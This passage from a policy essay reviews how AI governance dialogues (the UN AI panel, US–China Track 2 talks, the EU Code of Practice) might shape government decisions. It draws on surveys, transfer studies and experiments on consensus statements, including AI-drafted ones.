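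Their objections concern money, staff and method. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It has not published its members' declarations of interest. Its support staff work in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

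The critics also object to how the panel handled disagreement. Forty experts from different regions and disciplines must have disagreed about a good deal, yet the report presents a broad consensus and adds that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell which points were disputed or how many members rejected each one. The diplomats who met in February had heard that good practice is to make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them.

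Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, adds that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for the developing countries, also explains why the founding resolution left so much open. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel runs, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on the rules, so they left the panel to write its own. Iran had gone further and wanted member states to keep firm authority over who joined the panel.

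The UN tries to protect its panel's independence mainly through how it chose the members. An open call and an independent review produced the list of candidates, and the UN describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution, including the UN itself. UN General Assembly rules require members to keep their disclosures of interests up to date. UN employees cannot serve on the panel. No government approves the panel's text, which removes the form of pressure that has caused the most trouble at the IPCC.

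These safeguards are meant to address the concern that a government or company could control the panel. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that any does, but they point out that outsiders cannot check. The UN's answer leaves this problem in place, because the resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require those disclosures to be published. The panel could fix much of this itself by publishing the declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and by explaining who leaves the room when a member has an interest in the subject. This would take little effort and would not delay the reports.

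Excluding company employees would be a remedy with greater drawbacks. Much of the knowledge about the most capable models stays inside the companies that build them, so a panel without their employees would depend even more on what developers choose to publish. Four company employees on a panel of 40 cannot dictate a report, but they could still influence the section on the risks of their employers' products, which is where a rule on stepping aside would matter most.

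The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. That gives her a reason to want the panel to succeed, and makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

### Small meetings with large ambitions

The Forum for Cooperation on AI is the private meeting where participants discussed the Geneva session and the California law. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels started it in 2020 to bring together officials and experts from several mostly rich democracies. Its format is close to a textbook example of a dialogue designed to provide input to government decisions.

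Before the meeting on 23 July 2026, the organizers sent participants a briefing paper on that summer's summits. The paper ended with questions for discussion, including how governance bodies should weigh capacity-building against safety, given the split in the UN submissions. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule. Afterwards, the organizers published the briefing paper and a summary that attributes views to "several participants" or "one speaker".

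The briefing paper saves participants an hour of explanation and gives absent officials something to read. The summary includes candid remarks that officials would be very unlikely to put their names to. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues, and some described China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments.

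Anonymity also makes a dialogue's conclusions harder to interpret. Participants "generally agreed" on the need for independent evaluators beyond the national AI safety institutes. That agreement would be notable if the participants included company staff, but not if they were all academics. In a meeting of reasonable size, the organizers could add a line on how many people came from governments, companies and universities without breaching confidentiality.

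The July discussion was not tied to a particular decision. Officials who attended may have used it in their ordinary work, and the organizers let them choose what to use. That makes its influence hard to trace, but a short meeting every few months costs very little, so it doesn't need to change much to be worth holding.

From about 2019, American and Chinese experts met in neutral countries to discuss AI in national security, in a series of talks between Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they worked quietly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the subject officially. The experts reached several shared understandings, including that humans must control and take responsibility for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

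At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked on a glossary, starting with six terms that included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side rather than negotiating a shared definition, which would have had to be loose enough for both governments to accept. A negotiator can see from the comparison exactly where her counterpart's meaning differs from her own. The experts didn't need anyone's permission to write it, because the definitions were already public.

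In this case, the dialogue had decision-makers to inform. Biden and Xi had endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and in Lima a year later they affirmed a point about nuclear weapons that the experts had already agreed on.

The order of events is consistent with the experts having passed the idea to their governments, and the Tsinghua centre was well placed to do so because its founder, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. But the experts cannot have given Washington the idea in 2024, because the American government had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. They may have helped each government learn that the other would accept the sentence, which is a smaller contribution but perhaps the one that mattered. Only the officials who prepared the presidents' meeting could confirm this.

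INHR, an organization in Geneva led by the former American diplomat Eric Richardson, has also brought American and Chinese experts together for Track 2 talks on military AI. The talks were again meant to inform defence and arms control officials, but were not tied to a scheduled decision. Public evidence that either government acted on the results is hard to find, as is often the case with confidential talks.

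### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. For example, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act left the details to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. About a thousand participants, from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders, commented on successive drafts in four working groups. Bengio was one of the chairs. Participants could argue for any change, but the chairs decided what went in, and nobody had to accept the final text. In that respect, the Code resembles a chair's summary more than a negotiated declaration, despite the number of people involved.

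The experts missed the May deadline and delivered the Code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission and a board of national representatives judged it adequate. That assessment gave the Code its official role. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission checks whether the company follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

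It is also much more specific than any text agreed at a summit. Signers that develop the most powerful models must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also let independent evaluators examine a model before release, with exceptions such as when it is similar to one already shown to be safe. The chairs could write such clauses because they did not need a thousand people to agree to each one.

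Companies had a strong reason to help, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the Code had failed. Developers therefore could not count on carrying on as before, which gave the Code's organizers the same advantage that Asilomar's organizers had in 1975.

Some participants had more influence than others. Campaigners complained that the leading developers got separate workshops with the chairs. They also objected when a later draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. Copyright holders thought the final copyright chapter protected them too little. These groups could not block the text because the chairs controlled it, and the Commission judged the Code adequate without needing their support.

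OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Among these dialogues, the Code is the clearest case of an input that a decision-maker was waiting for and used, although its use by a regulator does not yet show that it has made any model safer. Meta's refusal did not stop the process, whereas one government's refusal can stop a consensus declaration, and Meta is still bound by the Act.

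## Surveys and experiments

The record of AI dialogues contains too few clear cases of influence to show which design works better. Researchers have also polled officials and experts, compared government documents, interviewed the organizers of unofficial talks and run controlled experiments. Each method tests only part of the question, such as whether officials find a topic workable or whether readers believe experts who agree with one another.

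### What former officials consider feasible

In September 2026 Kimmel, a former American diplomat working with the research institute GovAI, published a poll of thirteen people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track 2 dialogues about AI safety. Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for US–China talks on AI safety from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments could lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

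Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics led:

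- AI models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

This suggests a weakness in texts that experts agree on among themselves. If officials already accept that a topic matters but doubt that talks can achieve anything, a statement about its importance doesn't address their doubt. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not last, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. An organizer could ask former negotiators to look for such problems in a draft before anyone signs it. An options paper could list the obstacles to each option.

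However, the former officials may be too pessimistic. They had worked on talks that often failed, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the subject. For example, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. People who run Track 2 dialogues have the opposite bias, since their work assumes that talks can succeed. Feasibility ratings are forecasts, and it is too early to know which group's were more accurate. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent said in September that the next step was to define shared protocols for threats that included cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. These threats are close to the poll's leading topics, but putting them on the agenda does not yet show progress.

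A sample of thirteen people is too small to settle the matter. If one former official changed a rating from 2 to 5, the average of the seven would rise by about 0.4 points, which could be enough to move a topic past 50 per cent. Recruitment is a bigger problem, because the former officials all came from Kimmel's professional contacts and the Track 2 group came from contacts and referrals. None of the former officials had worked for China, and none has to make the decision now. The two groups probably also differ in age and technical knowledge, so even a very large gap between them would not show that government experience caused it.

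Governments also have reasons to talk besides making progress towards an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that other former officials valued AI safety talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### Common ground in documents

Some of Kimmel's topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. Sixteen of the 44 came from companies. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line and marked passages about a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from the AGORA database. This produced 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries overlapped in each category and discussed any differences until they agreed.

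| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of interested groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
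| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is greater for risks than for ways of governing them, so participants in a dialogue may find it easier to agree that a danger exists than on a remedy. Shared categories can also hide differences. Both countries had documents on AI and dangerous chemicals, but a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the Biden order on AI addressed how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet.

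Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities and non-state actors, that standards bodies handle the safety of commercial products, and that Track 2 dialogues take up newer ideas such as registering powerful models. This would keep discussions of product standards separate from the most sensitive security questions.

The researchers did not calculate how often different coders reached the same result, so it is hard to say whether another team would produce the same table. Nine documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and one major source, the Biden order, has since been revoked. The researchers also caution that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable. A government may write that testing is important and still refuse to let a rival see its tests, and the former officials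 in Kimmel's poll doubted the feasibility of most topics, including some from this study.

Chinese policy has changed since 2024 too. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control. By September 2026, Chinese guidance named models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The head of Anthropic has proposed giving outside evaluators a right to follow model training at American companies, but the Chinese guidance includes no such right. An organizer who chose topics today from the 2024 documents would underestimate the agreement on risks, though disagreement over remedies remains.

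### Studies of transfer

Researchers who study transfer have mostly worked on peace talks, and they seldom find that an unofficial proposal became official policy. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found that they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. In the one case of successful transfer to an outcome, the organizers had carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Transfer often faltered because people and ideas from an initiative reached one side's negotiators more than the other's.

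Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004, interviewed 19 practitioners and held two workshops with others. They separated projects that aimed at a product for official talks from those that aimed at better relationships. This differs from the choice between an agreed text and an input, because the product could be either. After official talks collapsed in 2000, the number of projects aimed only at a product fell from 28 to 9, while the number aimed only at relationships stayed at 14, even though the later period was shorter. Some organizers evidently saw less point in producing something for official talks once those talks had stopped.

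The practitioners disagreed about how to reach decision-makers. One relied on elite participants, another on technical experts with political connections, and a third on journalists. Nobody had tested these beliefs. Contacting official mediators and getting participants into official delegations seemed to work best. One Israeli group passed ideas about Jerusalem to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried some of them out on the negotiators, but the summit still failed.

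Unofficial negotiators can also produce a detailed agreed text. In 2003 a group of Israelis and Palestinians met in London for three days to negotiate a draft peace agreement, the Geneva Initiative. *Ingredients of a Successful Track Two Negotiation*, a study of the video recordings, finds that the mediators made participants more flexible by calling the meetings an "exercise". An AI workshop could do the same by asking participants to draft the agreement their governments might accept, without asking anyone to endorse it. The Israeli government rejected the Geneva text, so the participants' flexibility was not enough to transfer their agreement into government policy.

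More recent evidence from Yemen and Syria is discouraging. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) drew on 31 interviews and workshops with 25 people, all of whom had organized, funded or joined talks on the two wars. Participants had tried to transfer results to the official talks in both countries but had largely failed, mainly because those talks had stalled. They gave few details of the successes they described. Neither design can help much when negotiators have stopped meeting, although an options paper could still help a government that is acting alone.

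*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), written for USIP, reviews the wider evidence. Most studies of dialogues that try to solve a policy problem cover a single case, and few researchers have used randomized experiments to measure changes in participants. One study it cites, by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren, assigned 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria to computer classes that were either mixed or limited to one religion. The mixed classes had little effect on prejudice but reduced discrimination. The subjects were students, so the result is weak evidence of whether a diplomat would act on what she learned at a workshop.

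The review also cites David Capie's work on Southeast Asia. He argued that transfer is most likely in times of change, when decision-makers are looking for new ideas. That fits Asilomar and the EU Code, where an official body was waiting for an answer.

### What officials want from experts

Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed senior national security officials from the administrations of George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Of 915 people surveyed, 234 replied, according to an LSE blog post (2014). Officials found policy analysis, case studies and knowledge of particular regions more useful than formal models and advanced statistics. The gap between what scholars wanted to produce and what officials needed was widest at the top of government. This suggests that a paper on AI testing should first explain what happened when a company or regulator tried each method, and then present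 a model of the costs.

Good Authority's *measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that the respondents came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and were fairly senior, although junior officials often make more use of research. TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022* describes a later round that covered trade and development as well as security, but only 291 of 3,579 people answered, and they may have been unusually interested in research. These surveys also concern academic work in general, so an official who prefers case studies may still want thirty experts to agree on what the cases show.

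*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, whose respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. The institute's summary, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that norms and other diplomatic measures would reduce risk but were eager for confidence-building measures. Of the 42 specialists who answered the nuclear questions, 72 per cent wanted specific measures such as sharing information about AI in nuclear command systems.

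Some respondents complained that officials lack technical expertise and depend on companies to tell them what AI can do. An independent options paper would help with that more than a general declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey. A published summary does not show whether respondents would trust an options paper more than a signed recommendation.

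### How readers respond to agreement and dissent

Experiments on public opinion suggest that people who learn that experts agree correct their estimate of that agreement but change their other views much less. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,527 people. Reading that scientists agree on human-caused climate change improved people's estimates of that agreement by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). Their belief in climate change rose by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

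The effect can be larger when people badly underestimate agreement and can act on it themselves. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš and colleagues told some of 2,101 Czech adults that about 90 per cent of doctors trusted the vaccines. Most people had thought only about half did. The information raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points.

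*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes an experiment with about 1,000 Americans in which reports of dissent from even a small minority of scientists reduced support for regulation. An organizer who prints objections beside a clause may therefore lose some public support. But leaving them out would mislead readers, and a minister who discovers them later may trust the text less.

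These experiments also give readers a better measure of agreement than most AI statements can. The Czech figure came from a survey of 9,650 doctors, whereas the signers of an IDAIS statement are invited guests. The experiments' subjects were members of the public, who did not have to choose a policy or carry it out.

Experiments have tested how officials respond to information, but not how they respond to signed consensus statements. Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters help to collect taxes, and those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This is good evidence that input can change policy, although the letters were cheap and simple, and a mayor could introduce them without anyone else's consent.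 Rules on AI testing are more expensive and more complex, and are harder for one official to introduce alone.

Some direct evidence also supports comparing options. In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (2024), Toma and Bell asked senior US government officials to value public programmes. When officials saw a programme on its own, a 10 per cent greater impact raised their valuation by only about 3 per cent. The figure rose to about 5 per cent when they had a decision aid, which either showed two programmes side by side or converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. An options paper can do both if its writers can estimate what each way of testing AI models would achieve.

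### Common statements drafted by AI

AI can make an agreed text quicker to write. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

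Participants preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment did not compare the AI with a skilled diplomat. The system also used a language model from 2022, and current models write much better. Even with better drafting, an official would still have to clear the text with her ministry.

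Later work involved people on two sides of a war rather than volunteers discussing politics. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, Konya and colleagues (2025) used language models and online voting with about 138 people between April and July 2024. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each one. The study had no comparison group, and peacebuilders are more likely to agree with each other than their governments are. Nearly half of Çuhadar and Dayton's practitioners had raised the same worry, saying it was hard to recruit anyone beyond the "usual suspects".

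The same technology can also describe disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write five statements meant to represent, together, a population's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In a trial with 100 Americans, more than four in five felt well represented. A workshop could produce a similar set in an afternoon, with the number of supporters for each statement. Officials would see how opinion divides without anyone having to sign an agreed text.

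### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the two dialogue designs directly. A researcher would have to assign similar dialogues at random to end in an agreed text or an options paper, and record what officials did. If one design affected a decision in 20 per cent of cases and the other in 10 per cent, the researcher would need about 200 dialogues of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Kimmel cites a count of only 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West.

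A cheaper experiment would vary only the document. One workshop could produce both a signed recommendation and an options paper from the same evidence, and a researcher could send each to a random half of several hundred officials who face a similar choice, as Hjort and colleagues did with information for mayors. That would show which document officials use, but not how the prospect of signing changes who comes to the workshop or what they say there. For that, a researcher could randomly vary the wording of the invitations and count who accepts.
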